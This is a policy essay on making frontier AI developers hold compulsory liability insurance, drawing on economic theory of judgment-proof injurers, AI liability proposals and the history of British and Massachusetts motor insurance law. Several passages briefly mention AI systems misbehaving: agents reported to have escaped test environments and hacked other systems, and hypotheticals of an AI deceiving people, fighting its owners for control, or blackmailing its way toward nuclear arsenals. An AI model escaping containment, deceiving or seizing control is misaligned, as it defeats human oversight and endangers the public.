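# Requiring Liability Insurance Before Frontier AI Systems Are Deployed: Lessons from Compulsory Motor Insurance

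## Why the law makes people insure against harming others

Compulsory liability insurance laws let people carry on a risky activity only if they hold insurance to pay those they injure. The familiar example is motor insurance, which drivers have been required to hold for about a century. Some writers on AI policy want a similar rule for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They propose an insurance condition, under which a developer would get a licence to deploy a new system only if it held the required cover.

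Lawmakers were once suspicious of liability insurance because damages are partly meant to discourage bad behaviour, and people insured against paying them seem free to be careless. The Harvard economist Steven Shavell, in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000), cites the legal scholar André Tunc's remark that such insurance "would have been unthinkable" at the start of the nineteenth century. The Soviet Union banned it outright. Yet by 1990 insurers were making more than nine-tenths of all liability payments for accidents and similar wrongs in the United States. Shavell also developed much of the theory that explains why a government might require people to have liability insurance.

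### Liability and the policies that pay for it

A person who injures someone else may owe the victim money, called damages. Under negligence, the injurer owes damages only if the harm came from a failure to take reasonable care, whereas strict liability requires injurers to pay however careful they were. According to *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008), negligence is the usual rule, and courts apply strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives.

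The two rules also differ in how they treat the decision to do something risky. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a court hearing a negligence claim against a driver will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether the driver needed such a large car. So a careful driver pays nothing for the accidents that careful driving still causes, and has less reason to avoid the trip. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that AI developers already owe a duty of reasonable care under American law. They consider strict liability conceivable, but courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities to which it applies.

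Third-party liability insurance pays people whom the policyholder is legally liable for harming. First-party insurance covers the policyholder's own losses. If a driver is liable for hitting a pedestrian and a lamp post, the third-party policy pays the pedestrian and the lamp post's owner, and a first-party policy pays for repairs to the driver's car. A victim with no legal claim against the driver gets nothing from the third-party policy.

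Every policy has terms that narrow what the insurer owes. The limit is the most it will pay for one event or for a whole year. Uncapped cover, which has no limit, would oblige the insurer to pay whatever a court awards, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that insurers typically want a cap. A deductible is the first part of a loss, which the policyholder pays, and an exclusion is a clause that removes some kind of loss from the policy. Insurers also buy insurance from other insurers, called reinsurance, for their own largest losses.

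### What goes into a premium

An insurer prices a policy by starting with the expected loss, which is the chance of a claim multiplied by its size, and adding its expenses and a profit. A driver with a one-in-twenty chance of causing $10,000 of damage in a year has an expected loss of $500. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Statement of Principles* (2021), a reference text for American actuaries, describes a sound rate as an estimate of the expected value of all future costs of taking on the risk.

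Premiums usually include a charge for uncertainty too, and Open Actuarial Texts' *Premium Foundations*, a textbook chapter, covers several ways of calculating it. An insurer with a million similar drivers can predict next year's claims fairly closely, so this charge can be small. Prediction is harder for a catastrophe loss, which the *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from the NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, defines as "a large magnitude loss with little ability to forecast". The insurer needs capital or reinsurance to cover such a loss, and whoever supplies it expects a return even in years when no catastrophe happens.

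Insurers also worry about moral hazard, the tendency to take less care because an insurer will pay. In Shavell's example, a $1,000 safety device would cut the yearly chance of a $100,000 liability from 10 to 7 percent. Someone with full cover, at a premium that ignores the device, has no reason to buy it. With only $60,000 of cover, he would have to pay the other $40,000 himself, so the device saves him $1,200 on average and he buys it. The fair premium also drops, from $10,000 for full cover to $4,200 for the smaller policy. Deductibles and coverage limits can therefore encourage care, provided that the policyholder has enough assets to pay the uninsured part of the loss.

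### The judgment-proof problem

Many people and firms don't have enough money to pay for the harm they could cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied injurers who are judgment-proof, meaning they can't pay the damages a court could award. Someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, since either would take everything they have. Such a person has too little reason to be careful or to avoid the risky activity in the first place.

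The same arithmetic applies to a large company if the possible harm exceeds its assets. Suppose that a developer has $20 billion in assets and that its system has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $200 billion of harm to outsiders. (These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real company.) Expected harm is $2 billion a year, but the developer can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $0.2 billion. A precaution that cost $0.5 billion a year and halved the chance of harm would prevent $1 billion a year in expected harm. It would save the developer only $0.1 billion, so a developer that cared only about its average profit would not take it.

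The table gives the yearly cost of each choice in billions of dollars, counting the precaution, any premium and the expected loss. It assumes strict liability and a premium that includes nothing for the insurer's expenses or profit.

| Who bears the cost | No precaution | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Developer without insurance | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Developer with full cover, premium follows the risk | 2.0 | 1.5 |
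| Developer with full cover, premium fixed at $2 billion | 2.0 | 2.5 |

An uninsured developer would need more than $100 billion of its own money at stake before this precaution paid for itself. Under negligence the figure drops to $50 billion, if courts treat the precaution as part of reasonable care, because a developer that takes it then owes nothing. Shavell proved more generally that a lack of assets is less of a problem under negligence than under strict liability, but that an injurer with few enough assets will be careless under either. Lack of insurance also distorts the decision to deploy, because the developer comes out ahead on any system that earns it more than $0.2 billion a year, even one that does far more expected harm than it brings in. A $2 trillion disaster would cost its shareholders no more than a $200 billion one. As Weil observes, once the harm is large enough to bankrupt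 the company, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets.

Such a developer would probably buy little insurance voluntarily, because full cover would cost $2 billion and nine-tenths of that would pay for harm the developer would not have paid for without insurance. In Shavell's model, an injurer in this position buys no cover if it is indifferent to risk, and even one that dislikes risk buys none if its assets are low enough. The basic economic case for compulsion is that the parties whose insurance would matter most to everyone else have the least reason to buy it.

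### When a premium changes the choice

Suppose that the law obliges the developer to hold cover for the full $200 billion, and that the premium equals the insurer's expected payout. The premium is then $2 billion without the precaution and $1 billion with it. Spending $0.5 billion to save $1 billion is an easy decision. The developer will also deploy only if the system earns it at least $1.5 billion a year, which is the full cost of the precaution and the remaining risk. It still has only $20 billion to lose. What has changed, as Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes it, is that the premium draws the expected losses forward and spreads them over time. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk.)

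This result depends on some strong assumptions, the first of which is that the insurer can pay. An insurer with only $50 billion to pay claims is judgment-proof too. It would expect to lose $0.5 billion a year rather than $2 billion, and could set its premium accordingly. The precaution would then lower the premium by $0.25 billion and the developer's own expected losses by about $0.1 billion. Together, these savings are still less than the precaution costs.

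The insurer must also be able to see the precaution. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium whether or not the developer takes it, so the developer gains nothing by taking care. This can be worse than having no insurance. If a cheaper measure, at $50 million a year, also halved the chance of disaster, the uninsured developer would adopt it to protect its own $20 billion, but the fully insured one would not. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company worth $200 million that must carry $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. Once insured, the company might skimp on inspections and training that it would have paid for if its own $200 million were at risk.

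An insurer that misses carelessness before an accident may still find it afterwards and refuse to pay. Shavell shows that a policy with this condition gives the right incentive to someone who could pay the damages personally. The incentive is much weaker for a judgment-proof developer. Losing its cover after a disaster would cost the developer at most the $20 billion it owns, an expected loss of about $0.2 billion a year, while skipping the precaution would save it $0.5 billion. Refusal would also leave most of the victims unpaid. Deductibles have the same limit, since no deductible can usefully exceed what the policyholder owns. Motor insurers can also raise the premium after a claim, but that seems of little use against a harm expected once in a hundred years.

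Even if the insurer can see whether the developer takes the precaution, it also has to price the risk correctly. If it believed that the yearly chance of harm was one in a thousand rather than one in a hundred, it would charge $0.2 billion for full cover and take off $0.1 billion for the precaution, the same figures that the uninsured developer faced. If it overestimated the risk or charged heavily for uncertainty, it could stop a worthwhile deployment. If investors wanted even 2 percent a year for backing $200 billion of cover, that would add $4 billion to the premium, twice the expected harm.

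The calculation also assumes that victims can succeed in court. Insurers pay for harm that victims can attribute to the policyholder, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect this to be difficult with AI. Someone whose bank login is stolen, for example, may never learn that a model was involved. If only half of the harm led to successful claims, the precaution would save $0.5 billion in premiums, and the developer would only break even.

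### Requiring assets instead

Instead of requiring insurance, a government could require anyone doing something dangerous to own enough to pay for the harm it might cause. Shavell thought this too blunt. His example is a chemical plant that could cause losses of up to several million dollars but has expected losses of around $100,000. The plant should operate if its owner would pay $100,000 to run it, yet a rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude an owner who had less. In the AI example, a rule requiring $200 billion in assets would exclude a developer that could comfortably afford the $1 billion or $2 billion premium.

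*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares the two rules in a formal model. When insurers can observe how careful people are, the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement. When they can't, either may be better, because people take less care when insurance protects their assets. Even cover too small to prevent bankruptcy weakens care somewhat, since the premium reduces what a person has left to lose. Someone with $200,000 who pays a $30,000 premium has only $170,000 at risk. The ranking also depends on whether care reduces the chance of an accident, as Shavell assumes, or the size of the harm. *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (Kim and Koh, 2019) reworks the model for the second case and finds that banning judgment-proof people from the activity could be the best policy.

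These arguments are about harm to strangers, such as pedestrians, who have no bargain with the driver who injures them. Shavell thinks such requirements tend to do more harm than good when the victims are a firm's own customers, because customers who understand a risk will pay less for the product, which gives the firm a reason to reduce the risk anyway.

### Paying victims and encouraging care

Compulsory insurance is meant to ensure that victims get paid and to encourage people to take care. Shavell suspects that compensation is the main reason such laws exist, but he thinks it is the weaker justification because lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate victims. He cites a survey that found victims in the American system received only 42 percent of what defendants paid, with lawyers taking much of the rest. If compensation were the only aim, first-party insurance or a public fund could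 provide it for less.

A rule can achieve either purpose without the other. If the developer has full cover at a fixed $2 billion premium, the insurer pays the whole $200 billion after a disaster, but the developer has done nothing to prevent it. Suppose instead that the law requires the developer's remaining assets and its cover to total only $120 billion, and that the premium varies with the risk. Halving the chance of losing $120 billion is worth $0.6 billion a year, so the developer takes the $0.5 billion precaution. Disaster is then half as likely, but if it happens, $80 billion of the victims' losses will go uncompensated.

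## Proposals to make AI developers insure before deployment

Under the strictest form of insurance condition, a developer must have a licence to deploy a frontier system. The licensing authority grants one only to an applicant that proves it has unlimited insurance for harm to third parties.

Uncapped cover would add a second party that has promised to pay, but it would not increase developers' liability, because courts can generally already award damages for all the harm. The insurer's promise is worth only as much as the insurer and its reinsurers can raise. An insurer could sell cover against human extinction very cheaply, because nobody would be left to claim. A licensing authority would therefore have to examine the insurer's capital as well as the policy's wording.

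The policy would also pay only if the developer was liable. In comments to a California working group on frontier AI policy, Weil and Arnold (2025) warned that insurance probably won't work without liability.

Tying the insurance requirement to deployment also leaves a gap, because a system can harm outsiders before its release. Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases in which AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. A policy that began on release day would not cover such harm.

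The actual proposals each relax at least one of the four parts, usually the last.

### Europe looks to car insurance

In an early proposal, the European Parliament's February 2017 resolution on *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider requiring the producers or owners of some kinds of robot to buy insurance, as car owners must. A compensation fund would pay where there was no cover, as also happens with cars. Parliament did not specify any amounts. It noted that motor insurance covers the mistakes of human drivers, whereas robot insurance would have to account for everyone in the supply chain who might be responsible.

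In October 2020 Parliament went further and drafted a regulation. It would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable for harm and required them to insure against it. The main operator was the business that put the system to use, but operators could also include a company that kept supplying data and technical support, as a frontier developer does when customers use its model through its servers. The draft capped liability at €2 million for death and injury, and at €1 million for property damage and some economic losses.

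All the victims of a single operation of the system would have shared these sums. If it had killed a hundred people, their families would have divided €2 million, or €20,000 per death. An insurer could easily have covered these amounts, but the victims of a large disaster would have borne nearly all of the loss themselves.

The European Commission left the insurance duty out of the AI Liability Directive it proposed in September 2022, deferring the question of insurance to a later review. The draft would have helped victims obtain evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year.

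### Making near misses expensive

The economist Robin Hanson started from a more extreme danger in *Foom Liability*, a blog post written by mid-2023. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself so quickly that it escapes its owners' control before they act. Hanson was less worried about this than some people, and wanted a policy that would help a lot if the risk was high and cost little if it was low. For each accident, the AI's owner would owe

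D = (M + H) × F^N

where D is the damages and H is the harm to victims. Lawmakers would choose M, a fixed sum, and F, a multiplier greater than one. N counts how many of eight conditions helped to cause the harm. Seven are about the AI: it improved itself, acted as an agent, had a wide scope of tasks, deceived someone intentionally, changed greatly in its values, fought its owners for control of itself, or stole from others. The eighth is that its owners monitored it negligently.

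Suppose that M is $10 million, F is 2 and an accident does $100 million of harm. The owner pays $110 million if none of the conditions contributed, $880 million if three did, and about $28 billion if all eight did. Hanson makes the payment rise steeply because nobody can collect damages after an AI has killed everyone. He wants to penalise smaller accidents that resemble the start of such a disaster, and to charge more the closer the resemblance. However, some of the conditions, such as agency and a wide scope of tasks, have since become common in AI products. If those two contributed to a routine mistake, the owner would owe four times the base sum.

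Hanson would make this liability strict, because nobody knows what proper care looks like with AI as courts do with driving. If the harm could exceed the owner's wealth, the owner would have to hold insurance to prove that it could pay. Hanson names no amount, but D has no ceiling, so the proposal, read literally, would require nearly uncapped cover. The insurer would have to predict N as well as H, since meeting eight conditions instead of three multiplies the damages for the same harm by 32. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is much more pessimistic about AI than Hanson, could see the scheme "actually helping" if it were enforced worldwide.

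Bayesian Investor (2023), in a reply also called *Foom Liability*, proposed that the most ambitious AI labs insure against roughly $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. In one imagined accident, an AI hacks and blackmails its way into apparent control of several nuclear arsenals before people shut it down, with no clear harm to anyone innocent. A penalty of about $10 billion, give or take a factor of ten, seemed right to the blogger, who thought much more would leave only the wealthiest organisations able to work on the most advanced AI.

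The blogger guessed that such a rule would supply a tenth of the ideal incentive, because no company could pay for the worst accidents. Even that could still help with the main worry, an overconfident lab whose insurer saw a 5 percent chance of a minor war where the blogger saw a 5 percent chance of extinction. The precautions the lab took to avoid paying for the war might also prevent extinction.

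The post's forecast is still pessimistic, even with an international agreement behind the rule. The most likely outcome, at 55 percent, is a leaky ban, in which established labs postpone risky training while start-ups find ways around the definition of risky software. The post gives a 20 percent chance that companies carry on despite the cost, a 10 percent chance that only a handful of firms can afford cover, and a 5 percent chance that insurers won't write the policies, which would make the ban permanent.

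The blogger gives the remaining 10 percent to the hoped-for outcome, a delay of a year or two and more safety research. In that scenario, insurers first ask more than $10 billion for a policy, then sell one for $5 billion a year later and several for $3 billion six months after that. The blogger makes clear that these estimates are personal intuitions. At the end of the post, the blogger gives the whole idea a 5 percent chance of an important safety benefit and calls that a great deal given how precarious things look.

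A reader on the forum GreaterWrong objected that liability is for harms, not risks, so a near miss gives nobody a claim. Another reader replied that Hanson would add to the damages only when someone had been harmed, which the critic found easier to accept. This reply works for Hanson's formula but less well for the nuclear example, which has no obvious victim. A penalty there would be closer to a fine, which a liability policy might not cover.

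### Borrowing from nuclear power

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, kept the idea of near misses but took the legal structure from nuclear liability law. Frontier developers would have to insure against "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Only the developers would be liable for these events, and their liability would be strict but capped.

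For losses above the cap, including those no insurer could cover, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes compulsory insurance from the government. Developers using more than a certain amount of computing power would pay a fee for each training run, based on risk estimates from surveys of experts, including the developers themselves. Because developers would pay the fee before any harm occurred, it could influence them even where a disaster would leave no court to award damages.

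### Weil's case for insurers as verifiers

Weil came to compulsory insurance through the question of who should check that a frontier system is safe. One popular answer in American policy circles is the independent verification organisation, or IVO. The state decides what safety outcomes it wants and licenses private organisations, which compete to certify that developers meet them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that reached the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs to audit how they manage risk. Connecticut has already enacted a pilot with up to five IVOs.

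Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that under these schemes the developer would typically choose and pay the verifier. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies issuing securities could shop for the agency that would give them a favourable rating. The state could revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but officials would need expertise to recognise leniency, and the reason for using private verifiers is that officials lack that expertise.

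A developer would choose and pay its insurer, as it would an independent verification organization (IVO). But in Weil's view, an insurer, unlike an IVO, would lose money on claims if it underestimated the risk and lose the customer if it overestimated it. The insurer could employ the same specialists as an IVO or hire an independent firm to do the evaluation. It would also monitor the developer during the policy and could require it to fix problems to stay insured. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent and followed rules of conduct, neither of which requires knowing which models are safe. Developers would get no immunity in return, unlike under SB 813, a failed California bill that would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits.

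Supporters of IVOs often cite Underwriters Laboratories, the private certifier whose mark appears on billions of products, because its tests are rigorous even though manufacturers pay for them. Weil replies that fire insurers backed the laboratory when it began in 1894, since they paid when faulty wiring burned a building down. Manufacturers can pay for the tests today without making them less rigorous because the person who buys a toaster is usually the one it might electrocute, and so looks for the mark. The buyer of an AI system that attacks some other company's computers has much less reason to care whether the system was certified.

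Weil uses motor insurance as a model for AI. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars on, among other things, how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Weil thinks the institute rates cars honestly because insurers lose money if the ratings are wrong. The comparison somewhat overstates how well this would work for AI. Car insurers see so many crashes that a bad rating should show up in their claims fairly soon. An insurer of frontier developers would have only a handful of customers and might wait decades for its first very large claim. Until then, a careless insurer would look at least as profitable as a careful one and could charge lower premiums.

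Weil concedes much of this for the rarest and largest disasters. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and no private pool of capital could cover a similar loss from AI. An insurer facing such a claim would be judgment-proof, so it would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. Weil would therefore limit the requirement to the "insurable layer", the harm that private capital can pay for.

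Insurers would have to disclose their assessments of the risks that the premium does not reflect and face liability for false assessments, and public oversight of those risks would continue. This weakens the claim that the government needs no expertise of its own, because somebody has to decide whether an insurer's estimate of a catastrophe that has never happened was false.

### How much the insurable layer would cover

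Weil doesn't say how large the insurable layer is, though a good part of the argument depends on its size. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), a survey of the insurance market, lists specialised AI liability products at $25 million and $50 million. The developer in the earlier example, with $20 billion in assets, could pay a $50 million claim 400 times over. Requiring it to insure for that amount might give an insurer some reason to inspect it, but would do almost nothing about the judgment-proof problem.

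Weil also wants compulsory insurance to solve that problem, by having an insurer cover judgments larger than the developer could pay. For a company of this size, the cover would need to be tens of billions. Even the lower end of Bayesian Investor's range is 200 times the cover offered by the larger of the two products.

Weil expects even partial cover to reduce the risk of catastrophe, because many precautions work against both small and large harms. The essay's examples are better security against model theft, stronger containment and closer monitoring of agents. A breach involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face had just exposed weakened safeguards and failed containment, which Weil thinks would also occur in the worst scenarios. The argument is persuasive for agents that escape control but seems weaker for biological weapons. A safeguard that stops a model from helping someone make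 a pathogen might prevent one enormous loss and hardly any ordinary claims, so an insurer that covered losses only up to a modest limit would offer little discount for it.

Harm beyond what insurers can cover would need other tools. One is to make every frontier developer pay a share when one of them causes a catastrophe. Lawfare has published a version of this, modelled on the US state associations that pay policyholders when an insurer fails. The government could also share extreme losses, as it does for terrorism. Courts could award punitive damages after near misses, in amounts that reflect the catastrophe that nearly happened. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes using catastrophe bonds to bring in outside investors.

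Weil's version also differs from a licence for each deployment. New models appear too often for that, so the policy would cover everything a developer does and come up for renewal every year. Some changes would make the insurer reassess it sooner, such as a new frontier training run, the open release of a model's weights, or capabilities beyond those already evaluated. Ordinary updates would not. Since the policy attaches to the company, it could also cover harm that a system does during testing. (On pricing, Weil argues that insurers have covered novel risks before and can charge extra for uncertainty.)

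Two papers from September 2026 proposed other approaches. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) proposed that frontier companies pool their risk in a mutual insurer. The Washington think tank CSIS was more concerned that insurers were withdrawing from AI altogether. Its paper, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, makes four proposals, which include licensed verifiers and a federal backstop introduced in stages, but no duty to insure.

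### What the law requires now

American laws on frontier AI concentrate on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers report the risks of their systems and the safeguards they use. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that SB 1047, the earlier version that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, addressed liability for harm, but SB 53 does not focus on it. SB 53 caps financial penalties at $1 million.

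New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes a similar Illinois law, SB 315, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, from 2028. None of these duties involves insurance or other proof that a developer could pay for the harm it causes. A first violation of the New York law can bring a fine of up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of a covered developer's annual revenue.

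The FRONTIER Act as written would not change this. Weil says an amendment would be enough to connect its audits to insurance, and thinks the bill's licensed verifiers and federal oversight already provide most of what is needed.

The Trump administration has resisted new safety rules and talks about liability instead. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. It is unsettled how much responsibility that law places on developers and how much on the people who use their models. A month later, the president's AI task force recommended softer treatment for companies that come forward (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). Even if courts held developers fully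 liable, lawsuits would not solve the judgment-proof problem, which is that a developer may be unable to pay the damages it owes.

### What developers have asked for

Anthropic has proposed detailed government requirements for AI developers, but insurance is not one of them. The proposals in *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would apply to developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and engage independent evaluators. The framework also gives governments several options for blocking or deterring dangerous deployments.

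The company has since turned the framework into a draft bill. Ghaffary (2026), in *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, reports that the bill would let the government block a model's release if it imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control. Rozen (2026), in *Anthropic Tells California Governor Courts Should Be Able to Block Risky AI Models*, reports that Anthropic similarly argued to California's governor that officials should be able to ask a court to stop a risky release.

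An insurance condition would be compatible with all of this. Anthropic says that complying with a federal safety regime should not in itself give a developer immunity or even a presumption against liability, so developers would still have liability to insure. It shares Weil's worry that developers will look for the most generous evaluator, but it would address this by giving them less control over who evaluates them and who pays. Agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, and a common industry fund could pay them. Evaluators would need to have no financial interest in the developer. An insurer could hardly meet that requirement, since it collects the developer's premiums and pays its claims, though Weil regards the risk of paying those claims as the best reason to trust the insurer's judgment.

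There is less evidence about other developers. Weil reports that some have said they are open to well-designed government requirements, and that AI companies are buying cover for their agents and helping to develop safety standards linked to insurance. The essay does not name a developer that supports compulsory insurance.

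## How compulsory motor insurance works

Legislators made motor insurance compulsory because people hurt by careless drivers could win in court and still collect nothing. Usually the driver had no money and no insurance, but even insurance did not always help. i-law's *Brief history of the insurance obligation and interaction with the EU law*, a textbook chapter, describes a pedestrian who was knocked down by a taxi and won £324 from the taxi company in January 1927. Eighteen days later, the company was in compulsory liquidation. Its liability insurer paid in April, but the money went to the liquidator, who had to share it among all the company's creditors. The Court of Appeal acknowledged the injustice but ruled against the pedestrian because he had no contract with the insurer.

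### Massachusetts, Britain and Europe

Massachusetts had begun requiring motor insurance on 1 January of that same year. Blanchard's *Compulsory Motor Vehicle Liability Insurance in Massachusetts* traces the debate back to two bills of 1919. Officials who reviewed those bills called a scheme like workers' compensation, which would replace lawsuits with set benefits, "an interesting possibility, but no more than that". A commission appointed in 1921 worried that compulsory insurance might lead to more injuries. It preferred to give the victim a claim on the car itself, which would have been worth little if the car was old or wrecked. Under the law passed in 1925, the state would register a vehicle only if an insurer certified that it had issued a policy. The policy had to cover up to $5,000 per injured person and up to $10,000 per accident.

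Britain followed with the *Road Traffic Act, 1930*, which came out of a royal commission on transport. Hansard (1930), the record of parliamentary debates, shows that members on both sides regarded it as an experiment. Colonel Ashley, a former transport minister, wanted the insurance rules to lapse after three years unless Parliament renewed them. He read out a warning from *The Times* that compulsory insurance had filled the Massachusetts courts with disputed claims and raised the cost of cover. The minister in charge agreed that the rules were partly experimental but thought a permanent law would force the government to fix any faults. He pointed out that temporary laws tended to be renewed every year without improvement. The Motor Car Act of 1903 was meant to last three years and was still in force 27 years later.

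Britain took a limited risk in making motor insurance compulsory because most of the market already existed. According to the same *Times* article, well over 90 percent of motor owners, excluding motorcyclists, already had insurance or enough money to pay claims. Insurers knew what these people's claims cost, and they promised not to raise premiums as a direct result of the new rules. The rules mainly brought in the minority who had stayed out. An AI insurance requirement would have to create much more of its market, since the specialised AI liability products described earlier have cover limits of $25 million or $50 million.

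Both laws also let owners deposit money instead of buying insurance. The deposit was £15,000 with the Supreme Court in Britain and $5,000 with the state in Massachusetts. Blanchard reports that the alternatives to insurance were used in a negligible number of cases in Massachusetts. Britain abolished its deposit option in November 2019. Large AI developers might find a deposit more attractive than drivers did, although one big enough to cover a serious disaster would tie up a lot of capital.

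The British Act had gaps that soon left some victims without compensation. It covered death and injury but not damage to property, and it left out most passengers. Another problem, recorded in Hansard (1931), was that under English law a claim for personal injury ended when the person who caused the injury died. Llewellyn-Jones, the member who raised it, gave the example of a vehicle smashing into his house and killing both him and the driver. His family might recover the cost of the house but would get nothing for his death.

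Insurers could also refuse to pay when drivers had broken the terms of their policies. The transport minister, Pybus, said he could see no practicable law that would guarantee payment to victims in all such cases (Hansard, 1932). i-law's *Third party victim's right of direct action against insurers* traces the modern rule, under which insurers must often pay anyway, to an Act of 1934. The Motor Insurers' Bureau, which all motor insurers must join and fund, began paying the victims of uninsured drivers in 1946 and of untraced drivers in 1969.

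Britain took about four decades to build the system that people now tend to think of as a single rule. An AI insurance law would probably need amending too. Road accidents revealed the faults in the motor rules quickly, and the losses were tolerable, but the wording of an AI policy might not be seriously tested until a disaster happens.

The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 72/166/EEC* (1972) made member countries require their own drivers to be insured, partly so that border officials would no longer need to check each foreign car for cover. Later directives strengthened protection for victims, and the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/103/EC* (2009) combined the directives into one text. It requires member countries to set minimum amounts of cover, maintain a body that pays when a driver is uninsured or unidentified, and let victims claim directly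 from the insurer.

The policy must also apply abroad. A British policy must cover an accident in France to the level that French law requires, or to the British level if that is higher. A similar rule would matter for AI, because people in dozens of countries may use a model on the day it is released.

### A pedestrian's claim in Britain

Suppose a driver glances at his phone and hits a woman on a pedestrian crossing. She breaks a leg and misses months of work, and a court would award her £60,000. The driver has £5,000 in savings. His insurance policy requires him to keep his car roadworthy, but two of its tyres are bald. (The amounts are invented.) Part VI of the Road Traffic Act 1988, "Third-Party Liabilities", governs what happens next.

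Section 143 makes it a crime to use a motor vehicle on a road or in another public place without the required insurance, or to let someone else do so. Section 145 requires the policy to come from an authorised insurer and to cover unlimited liability for death or injury, plus liability for up to £1.2 million of property damage in one accident. Because this is third-party cover, it need not pay for damage to the insured car or for the driver's own injuries.

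After the crash, the woman asks for the driver's insurance details, and under section 154 he commits an offence if he refuses without a reasonable excuse or lies. She still has to show that he was careless. If he had been driving carefully and she had run out from behind a van, she would probably get nothing from him or his insurer.

She can then claim the money in two ways. Since January 2003, regulations have let her sue the insurer directly, without first winning a case against the driver. If she does this, the insurer owes her only what it owes the driver under the policy. 12KBW's *Success for Cressida Mawdesley-Thomas in motor indemnity appeal*, a note from a barristers' chambers, describes a claimant who lost because he could not prove that the unidentified driver who hit him was insured under the policy.

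The claimant can instead sue the driver and, if she wins, have the insurer pay the judgment under section 151. Her right to payment then rests on the judgment rather than the policy. The insurer must pay even if the driver did something that would entitle it to cancel the policy, provided it had notice of the case no later than seven days after the case began.

The insurer also cannot use the bald tyres as a reason to refuse her claim. For compulsory cover, section 148 cancels any term that restricts the insurance according to the condition of the vehicle, the driver's age or health, the number of passengers, or the time or place of the journey. Her claim is also unaffected by terms that exclude unlicensed drivers or that end cover because the driver did something wrong after the crash, such as failing to report it.

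The insurer may even have to pay for a driver it never agreed to insure. If the driver had borrowed the car from a friend whose policy did not name him, or had stolen it, the owner's insurer would normally have to pay the pedestrian. One exception is that the insurer does not have to pay passengers who knew the car was stolen.

This protection has limits. Section 151 does not make an insurer pay if the policy was cancelled before the crash. An insurer that was deceived when it sold the policy can avoid paying only if it obtained a declaration saying so before the crash, which it will rarely have done. An insurer can also limit cover to certain uses of the car. In the High Court case *RoadPeace v Secretary of State for Transport* (2017), a road safety charity challenged policies that cover only "social, domestic and pleasure" use. A driver who carries paying customers on such a policy may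 have no cover for the journey, and the Motor Insurers' Bureau would then have to pay the claim.

In the example, the insurer pays the pedestrian £60,000. Section 148 then lets it recover from the driver any amount it had to pay only because the law cancelled the roadworthiness term. Even if the insurer were entitled to the full £60,000, the driver could pay only £5,000, and the insurer would lose the other £55,000. A century ago the pedestrian would have borne that loss. Blanchard made the same point about a similar rule in Massachusetts, where an insurer's right to reimbursement was "not, of course, always enforcible".

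This arrangement is probably the part of motor law most worth copying for AI. Suppose a developer hides a failed safety test from its insurer and its system later harms thousands of people. Under an ordinary policy, the insurer might be able to refuse the claim, and the victims would suffer for a deception they knew nothing about. If lawmakers copied the motor rule, the insurer would pay up to the policy's limit and then try to recover the money from the developer. It would therefore have a strong reason to check the developer's statements before selling the policy.

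The British Parliament responded to the taxi case with a separate Act in 1930, and the 2010 Act that replaced it already applies to every kind of liability insurance. If an insured AI developer went bankrupt, its victims could claim the insurance money without sharing it with the other creditors. But according to i-law, this general law gives victims only the rights that the bankrupt company had against its insurer. A false statement that would have defeated the company's claim could therefore defeat theirs. An AI law would need its own version of section 151 to prevent that.

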